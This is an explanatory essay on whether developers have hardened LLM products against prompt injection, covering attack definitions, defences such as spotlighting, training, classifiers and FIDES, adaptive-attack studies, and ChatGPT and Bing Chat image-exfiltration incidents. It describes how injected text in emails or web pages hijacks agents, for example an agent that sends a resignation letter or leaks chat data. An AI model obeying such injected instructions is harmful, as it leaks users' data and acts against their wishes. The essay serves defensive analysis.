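# Have developers hardened LLM products against known prompt injection, and how can outsiders tell?

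## What prompt injection is and what it means to harden a product against it

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model (LLM) follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. An LLM is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Companies now build LLMs into products that read email, browse the web, edit code and open files, where the model processes text written by strangers. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list for LLM applications since 2023, according to *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections. The survey also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections.

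Prompt injection has been publicly known since 2022, and developers still release products that are vulnerable to it. It is hard to say whether they have done enough, partly because the evidence is scattered and people mean different things by "enough".

### One inbox, one sequence of tokens

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. A colleague has moved a meeting to three o'clock, a shop has confirmed a delivery, and a stranger has sent a newsletter. Near the bottom of the newsletter is an instruction for any assistant that summarises it to finish with the word "pineapple". The assistant writes a decent summary, but it also follows the instruction and adds "pineapple" at the end.

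The developer is the organisation that ships the assistant, and it may have bought access to the model from a separate provider. It has written a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "summarise messages briefly". The product's code puts the user's request after the system prompt, then fetches the three messages and appends them, with tags to show which part came from whom. All of this, including the tags, becomes one list of tokens, and the model uses the whole list to compute the next token. Nothing in this computation stops the newsletter's text from affecting the output, and nothing could stop it completely, because a useful summary has to depend on what the newsletter says.

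Model providers do train their models to weigh the parts differently. In the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis summarise from several vendors' documents, the provider's rules come first, followed by the developer's prompt and then the user's message. Web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs carry no authority. Under that ranking, the pineapple line should have had no effect. Training makes models more likely to follow the ranking but doesn't guarantee that they will.

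In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the reason in models' internal activations. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the tags of five roles (system, user, tool and so on) and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which tags surrounded each passage. Because the wording was identical under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening, where the passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85 percent as reasoning with the correct tags and 83 percent with all tags removed. This suggests that a text's style affects the activations in much the same way as its tags, and Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs the tags when the two conflict. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) leak data, the success rate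 rose from 2 percent where this role confusion was weakest to 70 percent where it was strongest. The gardening result comes from one conversation on one small model, though they report the same pattern in others.

Damianakis and Psounis also give the definition in symbols, and it is worth having because the later questions about testing hang on it. The model's input is C = (s, u, d), where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the pieces of data. The model should follow s and u and treat d as material to work on. An injection places the attacker's text x somewhere in u or d so that the response R breaks the rules in s or departs from what the user wanted. If O is the attacker's objective and J a judge that decides whether R meets it, the attacker is after the x that makes

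Pr[J(R, O) = true]

as large as possible. There is a probability in the formula because a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, so an attack that failed this morning may work this afternoon. And the attacker wants the best x there is, whereas a test tries only some. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens.

That figure overstates the defender's difficulty. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, and Damianakis and Psounis argue that working injections draw on a fairly small number of recurring strategies. In the two public attack competitions they examined, only about 2 percent of distinct submissions succeeded.

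### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The early examples were all direct, meaning that the attacker was the person typing. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that OpenAI's GPT-3 would drop a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to output something else. GPT-3 still followed such instructions after he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain them. The next day the open-source developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He explained that the attack mattered because developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed.

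Others had identified the problem earlier. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, so OpenAI, at least, knew of it four months before the public did. Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term ten days after that report.

In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the model is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, a code repository or an email, without ever using the product. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications the researchers had built themselves. In the Bing Chat demonstration, the browser sidebar picked up instructions on a web page that were invisible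 to human readers. The researchers also pointed out that an assistant able to read and send email could spread an injection from inbox to inbox like a worm. They showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it did. A user who injects text directly is mostly a nuisance to the developer, but indirect injection lets a stranger attack a user who has only asked for a summary of an email.

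Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, although Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people use one term for the other. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce content that its provider trained it to refuse. Prompt injection, as Damianakis and Psounis distinguish it, overrides the instructions of an application or a user, whatever the attacker then does with the result. For example, getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is prompt injection but not a jailbreak, since no safety rule forbids the recommendation. Coaxing forbidden advice from a model that has no system prompt is only a jailbreak. Some attacks do both. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argued that developers who take prompt injection to mean embarrassing a model's vendor ignore it because they conclude that it is the vendor's problem.

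### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless website inserts a visitor's name directly into a database command, so a visitor who types database code instead of a name can get the database to run it. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never treats that text as part of the command. In September 2022 Willison hoped for the same fix in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had a GPT-3 model with separate slots, but injections in the data slot still worked. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".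 By April 2023 he thought the two-slot fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given the design of models at the time.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have the complete fix that SQL injection has. SQL injection can be fixed because a database processes commands and values differently, and a fix can enforce that difference. An LLM has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Detecting attacks, training a model to favour its instructions and marking which text is data can lower the odds of an attack, but they all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

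David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them can manipulate. Programmers can usually fix this flaw. If they can't fix it in an LLM, the developer has to assume that an attacker who plants text in the inbox can use any of the assistant's tools, and must reduce both the likelihood of that and the damage it would do. Where the remaining risk is too high, David C advises that an LLM may be the wrong choice for the job.

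The argument is about models, but a product also includes ordinary code around the model. That code can refuse to send an email to an unknown address regardless of what the model outputs. Such a rule is called a deterministic control. David C recommends relying on this kind of protection, so his pessimism about the model is compatible with fairly strong demands on the developer. He also hedges his claims ("may never", "a good chance"), which concern current models.

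### The three conditions for data theft

What an injection can do depends on what the product can access. In June 2025, Willison wrote that a product is open to data theft if it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send information out. He called this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft.

An inbox contains private data, and it also contains untrusted content because anyone who knows the email address can write to it. It is harder to tell whether the assistant can send data out. It can do so by replying to an email, but also by loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click, since the web address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the site. An assistant that cannot send email may therefore still meet all three conditions.

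Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, says his rule covers only theft and leaves out other harms, such as an injection that deletes files. He welcomed a broader version from Meta, the "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or data, and it can change things or communicate externally. But he pointed out that an agent with only the first and last of these can still do damage. Meta replied that such an agent should be able to change only things that do not matter, for instance inside a sandbox. At a conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, called both rules helpful heuristics but warned that researchers had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection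 Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### What "adequately hardened" can mean

If nobody can promise that injections will always fail, "adequately hardened" has to mean something else. Three definitions are reasonable, and in practice a product can meet one and fail another.

The known-attack standard is the least one could expect of a product. To meet it, the product must block the techniques for injecting text, or for getting data out afterwards, that somebody had publicly described before the product or version shipped.

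A product meets the budget standard if an adaptive attacker usually fails. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes the attack in response to how the system behaves. The standard means little until someone states the attacker's budget in attempts, hours or money. "Usually" also needs a number, the attack success rate, which can be counted in two ways. If an attacker gets ten tries at each of many scenarios, and exactly one try works in half of the scenarios and none in the rest, the success rate is 5 percent by attempts and 50 percent by scenarios.

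The limited-harm standard sets resistance aside and asks what an attacker gains once an injection has worked.

The inbox assistant could be built in three versions. The first can send email and has a filter that recognises published phrasings such as "ignore previous instructions". It meets the known-attack standard on the day it ships. But an attacker who tries different wordings for an hour may well get past the filter, and the assistant then forwards whatever the attacker asked for.

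This gap between known and adaptive attacks can be very large. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper used both kinds of attack to test twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaking. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Automated adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, and past the most resistant one 71 percent of the time. One of the attack methods had only 32 sessions of five rounds each. The paper tested each defence on its own, though, and a product may combine several.

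The second assistant has no filter, and its model readily follows injected instructions, but its code prevents it from sending anything, loading remote images or showing clickable links. The pineapple trick works on it every time, so it fails both standards of resistance. An attacker still gets no data. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which Willison described in June 2026, makes a similar trade-off. It restricts outgoing requests, but OpenAI says injections can still affect the content of a response. How much harm that does depends on the user. Greshake and colleagues had already listed false summaries of emails among the possible attacks, and someone who pays an invoice because of a false summary loses money even if no data leaks.

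The third assistant runs on a well-trained model that blocks 99 percent of an adaptive attacker's attempts, and it has full power to read, send and delete email. It meets a standard that limits the attacker to a few tries, but a real attacker can easily send many more messages. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance, an attacker who sends 200 messages has about an 87 percent chance that at least one works, and one is enough to forward a password reset. Willison's line that 99 percent is a failing grade in application security applies to a product like this one, but much less to the second assistant, where a successful attack gains little.

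A product can also meet a standard in only some of the places it runs. The same model may be used in a browser, a coding tool and a mail client. Each exposes it to different untrusted content and lets it take different actions, so a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

### Effort and outcome

All three standards describe outcomes, which may not reflect how hard the developer tried. A small company may limit the harm without any effort, by shipping a summariser that cannot send anything because nobody got round to building that feature. A large company may spend heavily and still ship something that a patient attacker gets through. If David C is right about the models, a successful attack does not by itself show negligence.

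OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, launched in October 2025 and offers an example of both kinds of evidence. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, listed the work behind it: extensive red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), new training methods, overlapping safeguards, and a "watch mode" meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks away. He also called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Willison took the list as a sign of serious effort and said it would become clear over the following months how well the protections worked. He tried watch mode on GitHub and a banking site, and it didn't seem to switch on at either. Unlike Stuckey's list, this is evidence about the outcome, though only from one user's informal trial.

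A test that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives better evidence of outcomes, though it also has limits. Anthropic commissioned the test from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, and none of the 720 injection attempts succeeded against its coding tool, Claude Code, running three of its recent models in "auto mode". The firm had kept the 72 attack scenarios from Anthropic, so the company could not have trained on them. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but he asked for more independent confirmation and described an attack through a malicious software package that he doubted any version of the mode could stop. The result is evidence of how well the product resists injection, but not of what an attacker could do if an attempt succeeded. That depends on the files and credentials the tool can reach, and the user of a coding tool decides much of that.

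## The known countermeasures and what a developer could reasonably have deployed

An instruction hidden in a newsletter can do harm only after the product's code fetches the newsletter, the model processes it and proposes an action, and the code carries out that action. A developer can intervene at any of these steps. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement among researchers that such measures can contain prompt injection but cannot solve it, so each measure should be judged by its drawbacks and by what gets past it.

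### Marking untrusted text

The simplest measure is to tell the model which text it should not obey. Riley Goodside tried such a warning on GPT-3 in 2022, and it failed. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposes also changing the untrusted text to signal its origin to the model. It describes three variants. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text, and the system prompt tells the model to obey nothing between the symbols. Datamarking replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so the signal runs all the way through. Encoding converts the text to base64, a standard encoding that looks like random letters and digits, and relies on the model to decode it.

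Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested three variants of spotlighting on 1,000 documents that each contained an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the instruction worked in about half of them without spotlighting, in 3.1 percent with datamarking and in none with encoding. Delimiting only halved the rate, so they recommended the other two variants. They also pointed out that an attacker who learns the system prompt can imitate the delimiters.

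Any developer can do this, because it doesn't require access to the model's weights. Datamarking did not hurt performance on four language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them, so encoding suits only strong models. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a version of datamarking that inserts a special token every eight characters (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). It added 100 to 200 tokens to a typical prompt and caused a small delay. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each piece of retrieved content. According to *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a newer training method, sandwiching also needs no extra model but lengthens the input with every tool response.

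Spotlighting depends on the model acting on the signal, and models differ in how well they do this. Shi and colleagues tested it against attacks they had prepared without the defence in place. It cut the success rate from 98 percent of test conversations to 3 percent on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only to 33 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it barely helped on Gemini 2.0. They think it works mainly by breaking up the attacker's words, so it would probably do little in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word.

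The position of a defensive instruction also affects how well it works. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a description of prompt injection in the system prompt left the attack success rate at 98 percent, while placing the same description after the retrieved email lowered it to 63 percent. With a late warning never to reveal private information, the strongest adaptive attack on Gemini 2.0 succeeded in only 11 percent of conversations. But that warning would also hinder a user who wants the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent.

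### Training the model to resist

A model provider can also train the model on examples of injections, paired with the responses it should give. StruQ, published in February 2024, does this. So does SecAlign, which uses preference optimisation to make the better of two responses to the same input more likely. Meta SecAlign, a successor with downloadable weights, followed in July 2025. A developer that buys access to somebody else's model usually can't do this training, but it can choose a provider that has.

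Shi and colleagues describe how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore prompt injections. They generated varied conversations in which a model used tools such as email and had private information in its input. They ran automated attack programs on these conversations and kept the injected texts that worked. For each one, they produced a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection, then trained the model on the results. They saw no noticeable loss of general ability, though earlier research had led them to expect one.

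Shi and colleagues then ran 1,799 prompts containing attacks prepared for Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5. The attacks had succeeded 92 percent of the time on the old model and succeeded 18 percent on the new one. But when the attack programs could adapt to Gemini 2.5, the most effective one produced an email that leaked a passport number in 54 percent of test conversations and a calendar invitation that did so in 95 percent. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Resistance did carry over to the calendar against a cruder attack that appends strings of odd tokens, whose success rate fell from 99 percent to zero. Shi and colleagues also warn that a more capable model isn't automatically safer, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow the attacker's better.

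OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a way to keep producing new attacks to train on. OpenAI built an attacker out of a language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a record of what the agent did, including reasoning that OpenAI hides from outside users. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before settling on a final version.

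One attack found this way was an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI says other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and that some used strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that still work, and by 22 December 2025 it had released a version trained this way to all Atlas users.

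The method takes a lot of computing power and access that only a provider has. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so an outsider can't tell how much it helped. The company said that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Classifiers on incoming content

A classifier here is a separate model that labels text as safe or suspicious. The developer runs each incoming email through it, and the product withholds the email or stops if the label is "suspicious". The security company Protect AI released one in 2024, and developers can also use PromptGuard, PIGuard or Google's Model Armor. Apart from Model Armor, whose design is not public, these are small models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Some research detectors use the main model's internal activations instead of the text, so only someone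 who runs the model can use them.

A classifier can run at the same time as the main model, so it adds little delay. False alarms are a bigger problem. Shi and colleagues tested one classifier on 10,000 harmless tasks, all summaries of spam emails, and it flagged 31 percent of them with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82 percent with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They believe this is because its underlying model had been tuned to spot unsafe content, which spam resembles. Asking Gemini to review its own work instead produced at most 2 percent false alarms and caught more than 90 percent of the successful attacks, though these attacks had not been adapted to get past the review.

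A classifier trained on known attacks flags text that resembles them, so it can miss an injection that reads like an ordinary office note, such as one saying that company policy requires deleting a temporary file whenever a meeting moves. A classifier strict enough to catch that note would also block a lot of legitimate office mail.

### Checks on outgoing actions

The developer can instead check what the assistant is about to do. In what Shi and colleagues call the user instruction classifier, a separate model receives the user's request and the proposed action, but not the email. If the user asked for a summary and the assistant proposes to forward a message, the action doesn't fit the request and the product can stop it. The checking model should be harder to fool because the attacker's text never reaches it directly. LlamaFirewall, an open-source package from May 2025, contains a similar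 check.

This requires an extra model call, and the action has to wait for it. The check also depends on how specific the user's request is. If the user has said "deal with my inbox", forwarding a message is plausible. OpenAI advises Atlas users against such broad requests for a similar reason. Shi and colleagues add that their tests involved a single unwanted action, and that classifiers may do worse when an attack spreads the harm over several steps.

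Another method, MELON (2025), runs the model twice. The second run keeps the retrieved content but replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the model proposes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the content and not from the user. The second run requires extra computation, and an attacker who knows the method can evade it by writing an injection that tells the model not to make the malicious tool call when the task is a summary.

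### Asking the user

Any developer could have built a product in 2022 that requests the user's approval before it acts. OpenAI designed Atlas to do this for certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, but OpenAI doesn't say whether Atlas would have requested approval before sending the resignation letter.

Approval requests take the user's time and attention. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns of confirmation fatigue and of attackers who persuade the user to approve. Somebody who has approved thirty harmless actions in a morning may not read the next request. Approval protects better when requests are rare and when the product's code displays the actual recipient and the full message, because an injection can also influence the model's description of what it is about to do.

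### Rules in ordinary code

Deterministic controls work even if nobody notices the attack. Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access its task needs, so a summariser gets no tool for sending email. OpenAI recommends a version of this when it suggests that users run Atlas logged out of websites. The product's code can also block images from unknown sites and writes to unknown addresses. Meta's Rule of Two similarly limits which powers an agent can combine.

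These are old programming techniques, and they limit what the product can do. An assistant that writes only to known addresses can't answer a new customer. Attackers can also get around the techniques in some cases, for example by using an account on an approved site to collect stolen data.

Fixed rules are crude because they treat an email to a colleague the same way whether the instruction to send it came from the user or from a newsletter. Information-flow control, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces to work from 1976, bases the decision on where the data came from. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) and Microsoft's FIDES (Costa and colleagues, 2025) apply it to agents. Both use a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which the model that plans the work never reads untrusted text.

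### One request through FIDES

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague, Maria. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's mail to an outside address.

FIDES attaches a label to every piece of data. The label records whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces were, and only people allowed to read both may read the result. For example, combining

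(T, {A, B, C}) with (U, {B, C, D}) gives (U, {B, C}).

Code outside the model can enforce two rules before any tool call runs. The first is that a consequential action must be based on trusted data. The second is that data may be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

In an ordinary agent, the emails would enter the planning model's input. They are untrusted, so everything the model produced afterwards would be untrusted too, and the code would refuse to send anything. That blocks the attack but also blocks Maria's summary. FIDES gets the summary out as follows:

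1. The planning model, whose input holds only the developer's instructions and the user's request, asks for three emails.
2. The code fetches the emails and stores them under a name, say EMAILS. The planning model receives the name but not the text.
3. The planning model asks a second, isolated model to summarise EMAILS. The isolated model has no tools. The code stores its answer as SUMMARY and labels it untrusted.
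4. The planning model asks to send SUMMARY to Maria. The code checks the request, puts in the text and sends it.

For this task, the policy requires the choice of tool and recipient to be trusted but allows untrusted text in the message. Costa and colleagues note that a developer may also waive the rule about readers when the request comes from a trusted context, because a user who asks to send something to Maria presumably intends her to receive it.

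The guarantee holds because the attacker's text never enters the planning model's input. In the earlier notation, the planning model gets s, u and some names, but not d, the data that contains the attacker's text x. If a is its choice of tool and recipient, then

Pr[a | s, u, x] = Pr[a | s, u] for every x.

No text an attacker writes can make an email to the outside address more likely. The planning model may still make mistakes, but the attacker can't cause them. This assumes that the labels are right and that the system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

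The injection still reaches the isolated model, where it can spoil the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the summary empty, and Maria could just as well receive a false one. FIDES also leaves a small leak, because someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may be able to infer something about the data.

The design has the most trouble with tasks where the right action depends on what the email says. If the user asks, "if anyone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar", the planning model needs to know whether anyone has. FIDES can have the isolated model answer only yes or no and pass that answer to the planning model. A yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, though an attacker can still cause a false yes. With "read this file and do what it says", the file has to determine the action, and the code blocks any consequential action.

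Costa and colleagues measured the loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and plants injections in the data. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o carried out 152 injections without the policy checks and, by their count, none with them. The injections were fixed, but the argument above does not depend on their wording. With no attack under way, the ordinary agent without checks completed 75 percent of office tasks and 99 percent of banking tasks, while FIDES with checks completed 59 and 53 percent. Many of the banking tasks involve following instructions in a file. A stronger model recovers some of the loss on travel tasks, where FIDES completed 41 percent with GPT-4o and 68 percent with OpenAI's o1. The developer also has to label the data from every tool and pay for the isolated model's work.

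### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The evidence for marking, training and classifiers came mostly from tests against fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the October 2025 study that Willison summarised, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues set out to show how little such tests prove. The study covered twelve defences, including spotlighting, sandwiching, StruQ, Meta SecAlign, MELON and the four classifiers named above. Another, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat it. The last two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly defend against jailbreaks.

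The automated attacks all generate candidate texts, score how the defended system responds to them, and revise the best ones. One method calculates from the model's internals which tokens to change. Another trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning. The method that Nasr and colleagues used most against agents has one language model rewrite promising texts and another score them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The table gives this method's results against Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. An attack counts as successful in a scenario if at least one of its texts worked.

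| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded (% of scenarios) | Adaptive search succeeded (% of scenarios) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 75 |
| Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 59 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 58 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 39 |

PIGuard held up best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. When the search succeeded, it typically took 13 to 46 queries.

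The other defences also fell short of their first reported results. Meta SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2 percent, but the search reached 96 percent. Data Sentinel was reported to miss almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker got past it every time. The same attacker beat StruQ in every case tested and had success rates of 100 percent against Circuit Breakers and 98 percent against RPO. An attacker who knew how MELON worked succeeded 95 percent of the time.

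Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Contestants typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Shorter successful texts earned more points. The contestants beat all 40 challenges. In the 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. Most individual attempts failed, however. Only 0.4 percent of submissions got past MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that was enough to beat the defence.

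With GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75 percent of scenarios to 47 percent, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would close the gap. They tested spotlighting with delimiters, the variant that Hines and colleagues had advised against, so the result is weaker evidence about datamarking and encoding. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs, because in most of their scenarios these designs finish planning before the injection arrives, so the attack is bound to fail. They note that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

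Training may be able to protect models better than the StruQ and SecAlign results suggest. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed, but training that generated new attacks against the current model did make models resistant, at least to attacks of that type. OpenAI's loop for Atlas resembles the second approach.

### Nine configurations and one output filter

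In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with a narrower goal. They put three made-up secrets, such as an access token, into the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. A second copy of the model tried to extract the secrets by typing to the first, making ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. They tested nine configurations, ranging from no defence to all defences at once.

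Deep and colleagues found that every defence used alone, except output filtering, eventually suffered a leak they rated critical. Input screening lasted 39 rounds before this happened, security rules in the system prompt 49, delimiters 84, a stated ranking of instructions 247, and security rules at both ends of the prompt 277. None had suffered a critical leak after 25 rounds, so a test that short would have made them all look fairly good. Output filtering, in which ordinary code blocks any response containing pieces of the system prompt, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or with the other defences. When they removed the filter but kept all the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused leaks, all of them minor fragments.

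The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the filter and the program that counts leaks both look for exact strings from the system prompt. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, both would have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't report how often the filter blocked harmless answers. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools. The filter suits a known password, but an inbox assistant has no list of every private sentence in the mailbox, so controlling where messages can go makes more sense there.

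### Whether adaptive tests ask too much

A developer might reply that real attackers have far fewer advantages than the researchers did. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who has ample computing power and knows the design, and they used the classifiers' confidence scores to guide the search for attacks. Real attackers seldom get such scores, and OpenAI counts on its private access to the agent's reasoning to stay ahead of them. Damianakis and Psounis cite a web scan that found about one injection per 100,000 addresses, and a Google measurement that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, though from an evidently low base. Nasr and colleagues also grant that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

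The reply is right about the scores and the hidden reasoning, but not about repeated attempts, because anyone can open an account with a product on public sale and practise on their own inbox. Shi and colleagues' attack programs did much the same, developing injections on invented conversations and then trying them on 500 new ones. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one program in every setting found an injection that worked in more than 70 percent of the new conversations, and a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to make. A scan of the web also can't count emails aimed at one company. The reply is therefore reasonable for a product with little worth stealing, but weak for one that can read and send business email.

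### A minimum for each year

These judgements concern which countermeasures were public, affordable and within a developer's control at the time. They apply to products that read untrusted content and can act on it.

- 2024: The developer should have withheld every tool the product didn't need, kept passwords out of prompts, blocked images and links to arbitrary addresses, and asked the user before sending, buying or deleting anything. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated indirect injection in 2023, and all of this is ordinary programming. It should also have marked untrusted text, since spotlighting had been public since March and cost very little. Training a model was a job for providers, and a small developer can't be blamed for not doing it.
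- 2025: The developer should also have chosen a model whose provider trains against injection, and should have attacked its own product adaptively before release. Google described both practices in May, and by October Nasr and colleagues had shown that a fixed list of attacks proves little and that a few dozen queries are often enough to find a hole. After Willison's June article on the lethal trifecta, a product that met all three conditions needed a specific reason for doing so. CaMeL and FIDES were too new, and cost too many tasks, to expect of everybody.
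- 2026: The developer should assume that some injections will succeed and have code that limits what the assistant can do after reading untrusted text. In December 2025 both the NCSC's David C and OpenAI warned that a complete fix may never come, so a design that depends on the model always resisting is hard to defend. For routine jobs such as summarising and sending, the planning model need not read the mail at all, and Microsoft has published code that shows how. For open-ended jobs, the product should have narrow access or show the user the exact action for approval. Providers should run adaptive attacks on every new model, as OpenAI already does for Atlas, and developers should repeat their own tests whenever they change models, because defences that worked on Gemini 1.5 did not all work on Gemini 2.0.

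## Known attacks that worked on shipped products

Published incidents give outsiders a way to check whether developers used the countermeasures they had. For each incident, five dates matter:

- when somebody published the technique
- when a countermeasure became available
- when the developer shipped the feature
- when somebody reported the flaw to the developer
- when the developer fixed it

The time from publication to shipping is the warning the developer had, and the time from report to fix is how long it took to respond. The figure that bears most directly on hardening is how long the product stayed open to an attack that its developer could have blocked:

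avoidable exposure = date fixed − the later of (countermeasure available, feature shipped)

This is an upper limit, because a change made after launch may have introduced the flaw.

The scope of the fix also matters. If a filter deletes only one format of link, the attacker can try another, whereas a rule that stops every feature of the product from contacting unapproved sites closes a whole class of routes. An outsider can tell the two apart by asking whether the fix would still work if the attacker changed the wording, the format or the feature.

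### Stealing data through images

An image in an assistant's answer can leak private text through its web address, and the user's browser loads the image without a click.

In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, Samoilenko describes an attack he tried on the ChatGPT release of 14 March 2023. In his scenario, a website secretly adds an injection to text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT. ChatGPT then puts an invisible one-pixel image in its answers, and the image's address carries data from the chat. The attack was unreliable. It obtained the user's earlier prompts or code fairly easily, but passwords only with great difficulty. Samoilenko also proposed a countermeasure, which was for OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from replying with such images at all. Willison (2023) linked to the article on 14 April 2023, so the attack and the countermeasure were public by then.

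Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found the same behaviour independently in early April, as he explains in *ChatGPT Plugins*. He reported it to Microsoft on 8 April because a comment or advertisement on a web page could make Bing Chat leak other text from that page. In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, he says Microsoft told him on 15 June, 68 days later, that it had fixed the flaw. As far as he could tell, the fix relied partly on a content security policy, which lists the sites a browser may load content from. The list for images contained four Bing addresses.

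OpenAI also received a report of the flaw in ChatGPT in early April. It introduced no fix until December 2023, and that fix was partial and covered only the web version, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. OpenAI took eight months to act, while Microsoft, which learned of the same technique in the same month, took about two. That suggests Microsoft gave the problem a higher priority at the time, though ChatGPT may also have been harder to change.

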